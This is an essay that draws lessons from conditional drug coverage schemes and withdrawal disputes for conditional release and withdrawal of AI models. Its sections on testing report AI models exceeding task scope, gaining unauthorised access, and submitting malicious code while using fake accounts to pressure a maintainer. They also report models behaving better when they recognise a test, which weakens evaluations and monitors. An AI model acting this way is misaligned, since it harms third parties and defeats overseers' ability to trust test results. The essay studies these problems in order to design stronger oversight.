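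A national NHS database records how long cancer patients stay on a treatment and how long they live. When NICE reassesses a new drug, it typically receives figures from this database for that drug alone. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports that these figures have rarely led anyone to update the cost-effectiveness calculations, even where this might have been feasible.

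Analysts commissioned by NICE recalculated the cost per QALY of several drugs with the NHS data. NHS patients typically did not live as long as patients in the trials. The cost per QALY rose by at least 20 per cent in five cases, roughly tripling in one, but changed by less than 5 per cent in four others. The new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11 appraisals reviewed.

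The analysts mostly picked drugs whose NHS results differed from the trial results, so the proportion would probably be lower across the whole Fund. They also had to assume that each drug's relative advantage over the older treatment was the same as in its trial. The data therefore could not show that the advantage had disappeared, which is the finding most likely to justify withdrawal.

Claire and colleagues recommend that companies include these recalculations whenever feasible and explain any omission. An AI commitment could similarly list the data the judge must consider, so that nobody can collect unwelcome figures and then leave them out of the decision.

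### Who designs, pays for, runs and owns the study

In most health systems the manufacturer pays for the data. *HTA decision-making for drugs for rare diseases* adds that most countries with such agreements require doctors to keep patients' registry records up to date. It is fair for the manufacturer to pay, because it profits from early access. The arrangement becomes risky when the manufacturer also designs and runs the study and owns the results.

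Makady, van Acker and colleagues recommend that a drug company should not have sole responsibility for evidence that might end coverage of its drug. They want researchers to publish the study plan in advance and collect a small set of essential data. They also suggest paying for the drug from a temporary fund, which some interviewees thought would give everyone a stronger reason to collect data, knowing that access was due to end.

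An AI developer could pay a fixed fee in advance to an outside evaluator that chooses the tests, keeps the results and is free to publish them. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business still has a reason to please the developer, so it would be better if a regulator or another third party chose the evaluator.

If patients can get a treatment only in research, everyone who receives it contributes data, and the payer can require a proper comparison group. *Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved* (Pijeira Perez and Hughes, 2025), which examined the evidence that followed NICE's conditional recommendations, mentions concern about NICE's growing preference for "only with research". Makady, van Acker and colleagues would make enrolment compulsory for everyone who gets the drug. That would stop patients from choosing whether to join the study, but it would not supply a comparison group.

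A developer that releases a model in stages could create a comparison group with little extra effort. If 200 organisations apply for early access, it could choose 100 at random to go first and compare security incidents in the two groups over three months. This could reveal a common harm, such as a rise in faulty code, but would not provide useful evidence about a rare catastrophe.

Interim checks should cover progress as well as results. After two months of a six-month permission, for example, someone could check whether the testers have the right version of the model and are on course to finish. Checking results early needs more care, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If researchers test a harmless product five times during a study, each time with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. Medical trials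 deal with this by requiring stronger evidence to stop early than to reach the same conclusion at the end.

### NICE's early recommendations for AI health tools

Health payers already give AI products conditional approval. In 2022 NICE introduced early value assessment, a quick review of promising medical technologies, many of them digital, that have little evidence behind them. A committee can recommend a product for use while the company collects more evidence, restrict it to research, or reject it. The process takes about six months. A favourable recommendation does not oblige the NHS to pay for the product.

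In *NICE and CDA Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Health Technologies*, Anwar, Gautam and colleagues found six assessments of AI tools by NICE and its Canadian counterpart up to May 2025. All the tools were for detecting conditions such as cancers, strokes or fractures. Five received conditional recommendations and one was turned down. The assessors questioned, among other things, how accurate the tools were and how their makers had developed them.

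After a conditional recommendation, NICE usually publishes a plan that separates essential evidence from helpful evidence. The company has six months to explain how it will collect the data, and then reports every year. NICE may withdraw its recommendation if the company does not comply. At the end of the collection period, most often three years, the company submits its evidence for a decision on routine use.

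*NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025) describes what its authors learned in the first three years. They belong to a university group that carries out some of these assessments for NICE, so they know the process well and have an interest in making the work easier. By May 2025 NICE had published 21 assessments and recommended evidence collection in 19. Evidence collection was not complete for any product, and the group expected the first reassessments in 2026.

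Lovell and colleagues' main worry about the evidence is that the agreements contain no quality standards. A company that collects poor data faces no clear consequence except a greater risk of rejection later. NICE can punish a company for failing to report, but it is less clear what it can do about one that submits a useless study on time. They fear a repeat of the problems with drugs, where companies often failed to supply the data they had agreed to collect.

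Most of the plans rely on data from routine use, but the NHS has few suitable data sets. Public funding has supported only seven research projects. The initial evidence can also be too thin to assess. Reviewers of digital therapy for depression could estimate cost-effectiveness for only three of seven products. Health economists have an old rule that it is always too early to evaluate a technology properly until suddenly it is too late. NICE allows the product into use and keeps evaluating it, which works only if the later evidence is better than the initial evidence.

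### Tests by developers and by outsiders

Frontier developers mostly test their own models. Their staff can examine unreleased versions and read huge numbers of transcripts (records of what a model did), so they can find failures that an outsider would miss. But they cannot show that they searched as hard as someone with no stake in the result would have.

Anthropic's own evidence has sometimes counted against its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic still released the models, and no rule connected the higher rating to any restriction.

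The same incidents show how an internal search can fail. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three cases of unauthorised access that it reported in July. It found a fourth only after staff who were assembling transcripts in August to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). This is only one case, but it suggests that preparing to show records to an outsider can make a developer search them better.

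Outside evaluators have less reason to hope for a particular answer. METR's test results matched Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.1 posed a low risk in automating AI research, and this is stronger evidence than a second internal test would have been. But outside evaluators are not automatically more careful. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a mistake left the models connected to the internet.

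But a developer usually decides whether outsiders can test its model at all. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. US export policy may have played a part, since the US government had temporarily banned exports of the previous generation that summer. A condition that depends on AISI's findings could not have applied to a model AISI never received.

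Outside testing can also stop for the evaluator's own reasons. In July 2026, models in AISI's cybersecurity tests acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra during the pause, despite the model's Critical cyber rating. Jones reports that AISI tested Astra, presumably without the highest-risk cyber tests.

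An evaluator's access to a model determines what its results can show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards turned off and internet access turned on, and that the model went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs. A test like this can show what a model is able and inclined to do, but not how often the released version, with its safeguards, would do the same. Testing only the released version shows little about what would happen if the safeguards failed.

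Time matters as much as access. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that skilled testers find, on average, once per 20 person-days of work. Two testers working five days each would miss it about 61 per cent of the time. With 60 person-days, they would miss it about 5 per cent of the time. If a commitment promises "external testing" without specifying the access or the number of days, a developer could satisfy it with a test that would probably miss such a flaw.

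### Monitoring and incidents after release

Evaluators can test only what they think of trying. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also describes monitoring a model during use and investigating incidents afterwards. These methods can reveal unanticipated failures under real conditions, but they can't rule out failures outside the records. For instance, a developer can see the instructions a model gave, but usually not what the user did with them.

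A low number of incidents may also mean that the search was poor. After missing the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A developer could better measure how much its search catches by hiding 100 invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds. Without a figure like this, outsiders can't tell whether a report of no incidents means there were none or the search missed them.

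Monitoring has the same problem. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a model doing something undesirable, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. If that continues, a month without alerts will be weaker evidence of safety for the next model than for the current one. A commitment can account for this by making the monitor's measured success rate a separate condition, so that access narrows if the rate falls too low.

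### When a model recognises a test

AI models can detect signs that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and their behaviour can change when they do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

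A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often the model did act on it by examining its internal workings as well as its output. It found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

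*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

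An effect like this would bias a test in a way that more testing cannot cure. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *t* its rate of misbehaviour in those tests and *u* its rate otherwise. The evaluator then measures

*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use but only 1 per cent of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 96 per cent of tests. The evaluator will measure a rate of about 1.4 per cent. If the commitment allows up to 2 per cent, the model will probably pass. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 will not correct the error, because it will only give a more precise estimate of the 1.4 per cent rate.

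Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. In the worst of the July incidents, which AISI (2026) later investigated, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure despite the model's reasoning about simulation.

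Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

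A commitment can therefore treat good and bad results differently. Serious misbehaviour in a test should meet the condition for withdrawal whether or not the model mentioned a test in its reasoning. A clean result should count in the model's favour only if the developer supplies evidence from real use and an estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. If the developer cannot supply these, the evidence is inconclusive and the default applies.

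## Deciding under sunk costs, dependence and lobbying

By the time an unfavourable result arrives, people have usually been using the treatment or AI system for months or years. Suppose a hospital has spent £10 million on an AI system that schedules operations, and a review finds that the system puts patients at risk. The finance director does not want to write off the £10 million. The head of surgery warns that moving to other software would cost £2 million and take three months. Nurses who worked without the system two years ago are angry that they might lose it. The supplier organises a letter to the health minister opposing withdrawal.

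The £10 million is a sunk cost that the hospital can't recover whatever it decides now, so it is not a reason to keep the system. The £2 million and the three months are a switching cost, which the hospital can still avoid, so ignoring them would be a mistake. The nurses' anger is harder to classify, because it comes partly from real disruption and partly from a feeling that losing something is worse than never having had it. The letter is lobbying, and though the minister may learn something true from it, she won't learn much about the patients at risk, who probably don't know about the risk.

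### Money already spent

In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on developing a plane invisible to radar, when a competitor had begun selling a better one. If the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on the plane, 41 of 48 people would spend the last million. If it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would spend the million.

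Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment at a university theatre, where they gave a discount to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, compared with about 3.3 for people who got a discount. The difference faded in the second half.

Later research supports a weaker version of this effect. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples, asked more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather. Those who imagined having paid for the ticket were keener to go than those who imagined getting it free, but only by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Two field experiments, one on water disinfectant in Zambia and one on mosquito nets in Kenya, found no clear evidence that paying more for a product made people more likely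 to use it.

These studies involved small or imaginary sums. In an organisation, stopping a project may also reveal who was wrong to start it. In 1976, Barry Staw tested whether responsibility for a choice affects later funding by asking business students to divide research money between parts of a company. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about another $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. A 1993 attempt to find the same bias in marketing decisions failed, so the effect may not be general. Even so, the person who approved a system should not decide whether to withdraw it, since this precaution takes little effort. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has a leading part in approving releases and would probably have one in reversing them.

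### The cost of switching

In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, Italian output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools that bypass such blocks. The results were more mixed in a later analysis of more than 36,000 people. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

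ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few firms had built their operations around it. Losing an AI system that runs a company's customer service would cost much more. That cost is a legitimate reason to hesitate, but a system's defenders easily overstate it. If the hospital's scheduling system saves £5 million a year and a safer product would save £4 million, the hospital loses £1 million a year by switching, plus the cost of the move, rather than the full £5 million.

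### Losing something and never having it

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class. The typical owner wanted $5.25 to sell a mug, while the typical student without one would pay less than $3. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler repeated the experiment in 2005 with practice rounds, anonymous answers and a careful explanation of the procedure, and the gap disappeared. In 2011 another team confirmed this result for mugs but found that the gap remained for lottery tickets.

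The broader finding that losses weigh more than gains has held up better. Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates in 2024 and found that people typically weigh a loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. There is less evidence about health care. A 2002 review by Bernie O'Brien and colleagues found only two health studies that compared losses with gains. In those studies, people wanted 1.9 to 6.4 times as much money to give up a benefit as they would pay to get it.

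Part of this difference can be reasonable. A patient may have turned down another treatment or moved house to be near a clinic, and would be worse off after a withdrawal than if the treatment had never existed. A payer that promised lifelong treatment also has a reason to provide it, though a weaker one if it said from the start that coverage was temporary. The rest of the difference comes from the feeling of loss itself, and a decision-maker who gives that feeling full weight will keep things that nobody would choose to introduce.

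One way to separate these is to ask whether new users should be allowed to start today. If not, the case for letting existing users continue has to be based on the harm that stopping would do to them.

### Five attempts to end Dutch coverage

Experiments can't show how much these pressures matter when officials face real patients. *What influences the outcome of active disinvestment processes in healthcare?* (Rotteveel, Lambooij and colleagues, 2021) examines five Dutch attempts between 2007 and 2017 to end or reduce insurance coverage of benzodiazepines (sedatives), drugs for Fabry disease, a stop-smoking programme, psychoanalytic therapy, and home care for new mothers. The researchers chose these from 34 possible cases because they differed from one another, and held 37 interviews with officials, insurers, care providers, patients' representatives and others.

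The researchers labelled the cases with letters instead of naming the treatments, to protect the people they interviewed. Coverage ended fully in case A and partly in case B. It ended in case C but later returned, and it continued throughout in cases D and E.

Campaigners applied little pressure in the cases where coverage ended and a lot where it continued. Care providers had the most influence. A member of an interest group in case C said that the minister needed the health sector's support for the rest of her policies. In case A, a care provider looking for allies found people who agreed with the arguments, but none who would say publicly that the treatment was indispensable. In case B, some providers thought that making patients pay would help their colleagues follow the guidelines. The patents had also expired, so manufacturers had little reason to fight.

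The Dutch system has four formal criteria for coverage: effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, necessity and feasibility. These criteria did not consistently affect the outcomes. Cases A and D seemed to score about the same on them, yet A lost its coverage completely and D kept it. In case A, according to a provider, officials insisted on paying only for treatments with good evidence. In case E, they accepted varied measures because the results were all in the same direction.

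It is harder to know whether pressure caused the outcomes. Officials decided who got a hearing, and they seemed to give better hearings to people defending treatments the officials wanted to keep. A patients' group in case A recalled having about five minutes to hand over a box of signatures. Some campaigns may therefore have failed because officials had already made up their minds. Five cases cannot settle this, and the interviewees were recalling events from up to 11 years earlier. The finding about the criteria is more convincing, since officials had good reason to remember their decisions as principled.

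Officials also told Rotteveel and colleagues that ending coverage was much harder than never starting it, especially if current patients would have to stop or change treatment. A civil servant in case D said that people who had been treated for years could not simply have their situation changed overnight. Support for ending coverage grew if current patients could continue their treatment.

Patients in cases A and B were vulnerable, and their organisations were weak. In case A, many patients considered their long treatment taboo and did not want to discuss it publicly. Lobbying therefore protected the patients who could organise, not necessarily those with the most to lose. People harmed by other people's use of an AI system would find it even harder to organise. For example, the victims of a hundred separate AI-assisted frauds don't know one another and may not know that a model was involved.

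### Pompe and Fabry disease

Three drugs received conditional coverage under the first Dutch scheme: alglucosidase alfa for Pompe disease, and agalsidase alfa and agalsidase beta for Fabry disease. Pompe disease weakens the muscles, including those used for breathing. Fabry disease damages the kidneys and heart, among other organs. Patients with each disease lack a particular enzyme, which the drugs can replace.

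*Governance of conditional reimbursement practices in the Netherlands* (Boon, Martins and Koopmanschap, 2014) describes what happened when the four years were up. One of its three authors worked at the drug company Abbott. In August 2012, the Dutch HTA body's draft reports leaked to the press just before their planned publication. The drafts concluded that the drugs were too expensive for the health they produced. Treatment cost between €200,000 and €700,000 per patient each year, and the cost per QALY was above €200,000, compared with the HTA body's threshold of €80,000.

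The leak caused public outrage. Patients' organisations had expected a negative verdict and prepared elaborate media campaigns. Many people thought solidarity required paying for treatment of rare diseases whatever it cost, and politicians did not want to put a maximum price on a year of life. After the drugs had been covered for four years, patients could also regard them as an acquired right.

Cameron, Ubels and Norström (2018) report in *On what basis are medical cost-effectiveness thresholds set?* that the minister decided to renew payment after the uproar. Boon and colleagues describe the institute's verdict on the three drugs as negative, but in its final advice the institute recommended keeping them with conditions. The evidence did lead to research on which patients benefit and when to stop treating those who don't.

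The campaign also changed how the institute thought about cost. The institute asked doctors and the public whether cost-effectiveness should influence coverage, and the public in particular was not convinced.

Makady and colleagues interviewed 30 stakeholders in the wider scheme. Half said that outside factors had significantly affected the institute's advice, and their main examples were Pompe and Fabry. Forty per cent said that removing a drug after the conditional period was impossible, even if the institute recommended it. One blamed the legal consequences, and an insurer said that its bargaining position was much weaker by then than at the start.

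The public's reaction was partly reasonable, because patients had no comparable treatment to switch to and stood to lose a great deal from withdrawal. But the €500,000 a year that a payer spends on one patient could buy about six QALYs for other people, at €80,000 per QALY. Those people cannot campaign in the media because nobody can identify them.

Cameron and colleagues interpret the episode as a mismatch between experts' cost limits and what a population is willing to pay. If they are right, the payer should have set a higher limit for rare diseases in 2006, when it could have applied the same limit to every such drug. Instead, it relaxed the limit for the patients whose case reached the newspapers. The four-year delay made this more likely because, as Boon and colleagues point out, postponing a difficult decision added a new argument against ever making it.

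### Prices meant to follow results

A payer can also threaten a price cut, which is milder than withdrawal. In 2002 NICE declined to recommend beta interferon and glatiramer acetate for multiple sclerosis, because the drugs cost too much for the benefit they offered. Patients' groups objected, and the Department of Health agreed a risk-sharing scheme with the four manufacturers. The NHS would pay for the drugs while researchers followed more than 5,000 patients for ten years. If patients became disabled faster than the scheme had predicted, the manufacturers would lower their prices until the drugs cost no more than £36,000 per QALY.

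The first results, covering two years of treatment, did not appear until 2009. Patients had done worse than predicted, and worse than the untreated Canadian patients used for comparison. The scheme's scientific advisers thought it was too early to act, partly because they doubted that the comparison was sound, and prices did not change.

The health economist James Raftery called the scheme "a costly failure" in the *BMJ* in 2010, criticising its delays and the involvement of companies with a stake in the results. In the same journal, Christopher McCabe and colleagues argued that continuing it was unjustified. The neurologist Alastair Compston defended the scheme because it had given patients access to treatment and to better specialist services.

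Later results favoured the defenders. After six years, patients were becoming disabled more slowly than researchers expected without treatment, and the drugs met the scheme's target. The ten-year results also showed a benefit. The manufacturers helped pay for this research, and the researchers had by then replaced the original comparison group with different Canadian patients. In 2018 NICE recommended most of the drugs at discounted prices and turned down one brand of beta interferon.

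A price cut in 2009 might therefore have penalised drugs that worked. But a formula puts little pressure on a manufacturer if those judging the results can set it aside after a bad result and change the comparison before the next one. The parties could have agreed on the comparison group in 2002 and made the price cut provisional, with the NHS repaying the difference if later results were good. A similar arrangement would suit some AI commitments. A developer could restrict a model as soon as the result was bad and restore access if the model passed a better test.

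### The campaign against Medicare's conditions on Alzheimer's drugs

Dutch and British campaigners fought for drugs that patients already had or had just been refused. In the United States, opponents of Medicare's conditions on new Alzheimer's drugs attacked the requirement to collect evidence in the first place.

In June 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab, the first of a group of drugs that clear amyloid deposits from the brain. The FDA used an accelerated procedure that allows approval before a company has confirmed that patients benefit. In January 2022, CMS proposed covering these drugs only for patients in clinical trials. According to the American Hospital Association, CMS's chief medical officer said that the treatment might hold promise but could also harm patients, with effects ranging from headaches and falls to more serious complications.

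Under the final decision of April 2022, drugs with accelerated FDA approval would be available only in randomised trials. For drugs with full approval, patients could also join studies based on a registry, a database of people receiving the treatment.

Genentech, Eisai and Lilly objected to one rule for the whole group of drugs, arguing that their own would soon have better evidence (Pink Sheet, *Not All mABs For Alzheimer’s Are Created Equal, Manufacturers Tell Medicare*). Republican leaders in Congress complained that CMS was overriding the FDA's expertise and exceeding its legal powers (House Ways and Means Committee, *Republican Leaders Blast Unprecedented CMS Decision*).

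In December 2022 the Alzheimer's Association, a patients' charity that receives some money from drug companies, formally asked CMS to reconsider. It attached a statement from more than 200 researchers and other experts, who cited new results for lecanemab, a second drug of this kind. In an 18-month trial, patients on lecanemab declined 27 per cent less than those on a placebo, a difference of about half a point on an 18-point scale. About one in eight patients taking the drug had swelling in the brain.

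CMS refused in February 2023, and the Alzheimer's Association (2023) said it was "appalled". Members of both parties also pressed the health department for wider access. According to McKnight's Senior Living, two House members led a letter that 72 others signed, and 20 senators signed a similar one. The House letter came in January, before the refusal. In June, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) wrote again to complain that the FDA had now approved two of these drugs but Medicare patients could get neither.

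The patients' case was strong in one respect, which was that they could not recover the time they lost by waiting. The Partnership to Fight Chronic Disease, an advocacy group with drug-industry backing, wrote that 2,000 Americans a day progressed from mild to moderate Alzheimer's and became ineligible for the drugs. If that figure is right, about 360,000 people became ineligible between lecanemab's accelerated approval in January 2023 and its full approval in July. Many of them could not have taken the drug anyway, for other reasons, and the benefit was modest for those who could. Still, a payer that waits for evidence is deciding for these patients as well as for later ones.

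Access also depended on where patients lived and how much help they had. *Façade of Evidence* (2023), by the Alliance for Aging Research, argues that CMS's conditions exclude many rural patients and people of colour, and that CMS has then used their low enrolment as grounds for continuing the conditions. The Alliance is an advocacy group whose donors have included drug companies, but this is still a serious objection to a restriction with no end date.

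Eli Lilly, which makes one of the drugs, funded AmerisourceBergen's *Cost and Resource Burden of Coverage With Evidence Development*, although the authors kept editorial control. The paper reports that setting up a registry takes 18 to 24 months on average. Hospitals had to pay $25,000 a year in 2019 to take part in the registry for the heart valve procedure TAVR, and doctors had to complete an 11-page form for each patient. Large city hospitals can meet requirements like these more easily.

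The paper concluded that such conditions place an undue burden on doctors and patients, but the responses to its survey of 400 clinicians were more mixed. When asked what they knew of CED, 26 per cent responded positively, 17 per cent negatively and the rest neutrally or with miscellaneous remarks. Neurologists and dementia specialists, however, generally reacted badly to the conditions on the Alzheimer's drugs. Few of the clinicians worked in rural areas, so the survey provides little direct evidence about rural patients, who probably had the most trouble getting treatment.

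CMS eventually opened access but kept its condition. In the statement refusing to reconsider, CMS (2023) had promised broader coverage for any drug of this kind on the day it gained full approval. Patients would qualify if their doctor took part in a registry and they had suitable follow-up care (American Hospital Association, *CMS announces new details on plan to cover new Alzheimer’s drugs*, 2023). When lecanemab gained full approval that July, the Alzheimer’s Association welcomed what it called a "low touch registry" but again asked CMS to reopen the decision (*Association to Also Work with Other Payers, Health Systems*, 2023). Pink Sheet's *Leqembi Coverage Expansion* reported that the manufacturers, Biogen and Eisai, hoped to have no registry at all.

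The campaign may have made the registry requirements lighter, but the 2022 decision had already allowed for registries. Doctors submit data at the start of treatment and then every six months for up to two years. CMS's *Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid for the Treatment of Alzheimer’s Disease (AD)* lists four approved studies, only one of which has the word "comparative" in its title. The Alzheimer's Association runs one of the other three, which helps to fulfil a requirement the Association campaigned against. A light registry lets more patients in but is less likely to show convincingly that a drug does not work.

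The campaign was still going in August 2026, when the Partnership to Fight Chronic Disease urged CMS to drop the registry, according to Targeted News Service. By then CMS had kept some form of the condition for more than four years, despite pressure from both parties, the manufacturers and a large charity. The Dutch minister gave way much sooner over Pompe and Fabry. The two cases differed in many ways, but one important difference is that few Medicare patients were taking an Alzheimer's drug when CMS imposed its condition, whereas the Dutch minister would have been taking away a benefit that patients already had.

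### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner prefers it today but will prefer to abandon it when the time comes. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government that does not want people to build there may announce that it will never protect their houses. Once the houses exist, building a dam is better than letting them flood, so people who foresee this will build there anyway.

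An AI developer's promise to withdraw a model can fail in the same way. Let *L* be what the developer would lose from now on by withdrawing the model, *P* the penalty it expects for breaking its promise, and *H* the part of the model's future harm that it would bear itself, for instance through compensation claims. A developer that considers only its own interests withdraws if

*L* < *P* + *H*

In a constructed example, the developer faces a 20 per cent chance of a $400 million fine, so *P* is $80 million. *H* is $40 million, which brings the total to $120 million. The loss from withdrawing grows steadily as customers sign up and build products on the model.

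| Months since release | Loss from withdrawing (*L*) | Penalty plus harm borne (*P* + *H*) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50 million | $120 million | Withdraws |
| 6 | $100 million | $120 million | Withdraws |
| 12 | $200 million | $120 million | Keeps the model |
| 24 | $400 million | $120 million | Keeps the model |

The developer stops being willing to withdraw after a little more than seven months, even though the danger has not changed and its promise may have been sincere. A study that takes a year will finish too late to affect the decision, however good it is.

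The cost of training the model is irrelevant to this comparison, whether it was $100 million or $5 billion. If managers mistakenly counted $80 million of it as a loss from withdrawing, they would keep the model at month 3 as well, because the apparent loss would be $130 million, more than the $120 million weighed against it. Correcting this error would change the decision at month 3 but not at month 24, when the real future loss is large enough on its own for managers to keep the model.

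Withdrawing at month 24 would be worthwhile for the developer only if the expected penalty exceeded $360 million. With a 20 per cent chance of enforcement, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion. A fine that seems large enough to deter the developer at release can therefore be too small two years later, unless it grows with the developer's revenue.

Keeping a model can be better for society even when it breaks the developer's promise. Suppose that withdrawing the model at month 24 would cost the developer $400 million and its users $300 million. If the model would otherwise do $1 billion of harm, withdrawal is better overall, but the developer won't choose it because most of the harm falls on other people. If the harm would be only $500 million, keeping the model is better.

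Customers' beliefs can also change the loss. If customers expect the developer to keep the model whatever happens, they will build on it without a fallback, and the loss at month 24 will be $400 million. If they believe the promise, they may keep their products compatible with the developer's previous model, so that most would remain customers after a withdrawal. If the loss is then only $100 million, the developer would withdraw the model. Either belief can therefore prove correct because enough customers hold it.

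### Revenue, users, investors and rivals

The loss from withdrawing can grow quickly. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. A month without sales would have cost it about $80 million in January and more than $400 million in August. Withdrawing one model would cost less than these company-wide figures because some customers would move to another of its models.

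A model is hardest to withdraw in the middle of its commercial life, when its user base is largest and testers have had time to find its faults. The loss from withdrawing it shrinks again once a successor is on sale, but by then most users have left, so withdrawal protects fewer people.

Business customers cannot always stop a developer from withdrawing access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, had to its Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was rumoured to be buying Windsurf, and Anthropic saw little reason to supply a competitor. Windsurf stayed in business by using other suppliers and other models. A developer can evidently impose switching costs on a customer when doing so serves its interests. In the model's terms, *L* was small for Anthropic, and the cost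 to Windsurf did not affect Anthropic's decision unless Windsurf could make Anthropic pay for it.

Users who are attached to a chatbot can have more influence than their spending suggests. In early 2023 the company behind Replika, a chatbot that many people treated as a friend or partner, removed its erotic conversations. Some users described the change as a bereavement. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February, but not for newcomers. The feature was the same for both groups, so the company was responding to what existing users had lost. Similar complaints helped bring back GPT-4o in 2025. The distress was real in both cases and should count in decisions about withdrawal, but it is not evidence that a system is safe, and deeply attached users may be among those the system can harm most.

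Staff and investors can force the reversal of a decision even when the people who made it had full legal authority. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, so many had a lot of money at stake. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board members who had fired him left. Although the dispute was not about withdrawing a model, a board that withdrew OpenAI's main product could expect opposition from the same people for some of the same reasons.

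Rivals increase a developer's loss from withdrawing a model, because customers who leave may never return. They also reduce the harm that withdrawal prevents. If 80 per cent of the people misusing a model would switch to an equally dangerous competitor, withdrawal would prevent only a fifth of the harm. This concern is valid and explains the competitor clauses in developers' frameworks, but every developer can use it at once to justify keeping its own model on sale. A developer that relies on it should have to produce evidence that the competing model is as dangerous and that users would switch to it.

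Organised AI lobbying has so far focused on the rules, much as the Alzheimer's campaign did. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes candidates who favour what it considers excessive AI regulation. Defeating a strict rule before it passes is cheaper for a company than fighting a withdrawal later, and attracts less attention.

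The judge of an AI commitment will need to hear from developers and users, because they know most about the cost of switching. The judge can limit their advantage by setting the procedure before the system is released. CMS published the names of the organisations it met about the Alzheimer's drugs in its *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Tracking Sheet*, and the judge could do the same. The judge could also require everyone who asks for continued access to list future costs separately from money already spent, and pay someone to argue for people who don't use the system but would suffer if it failed.

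## Carrying out the withdrawal

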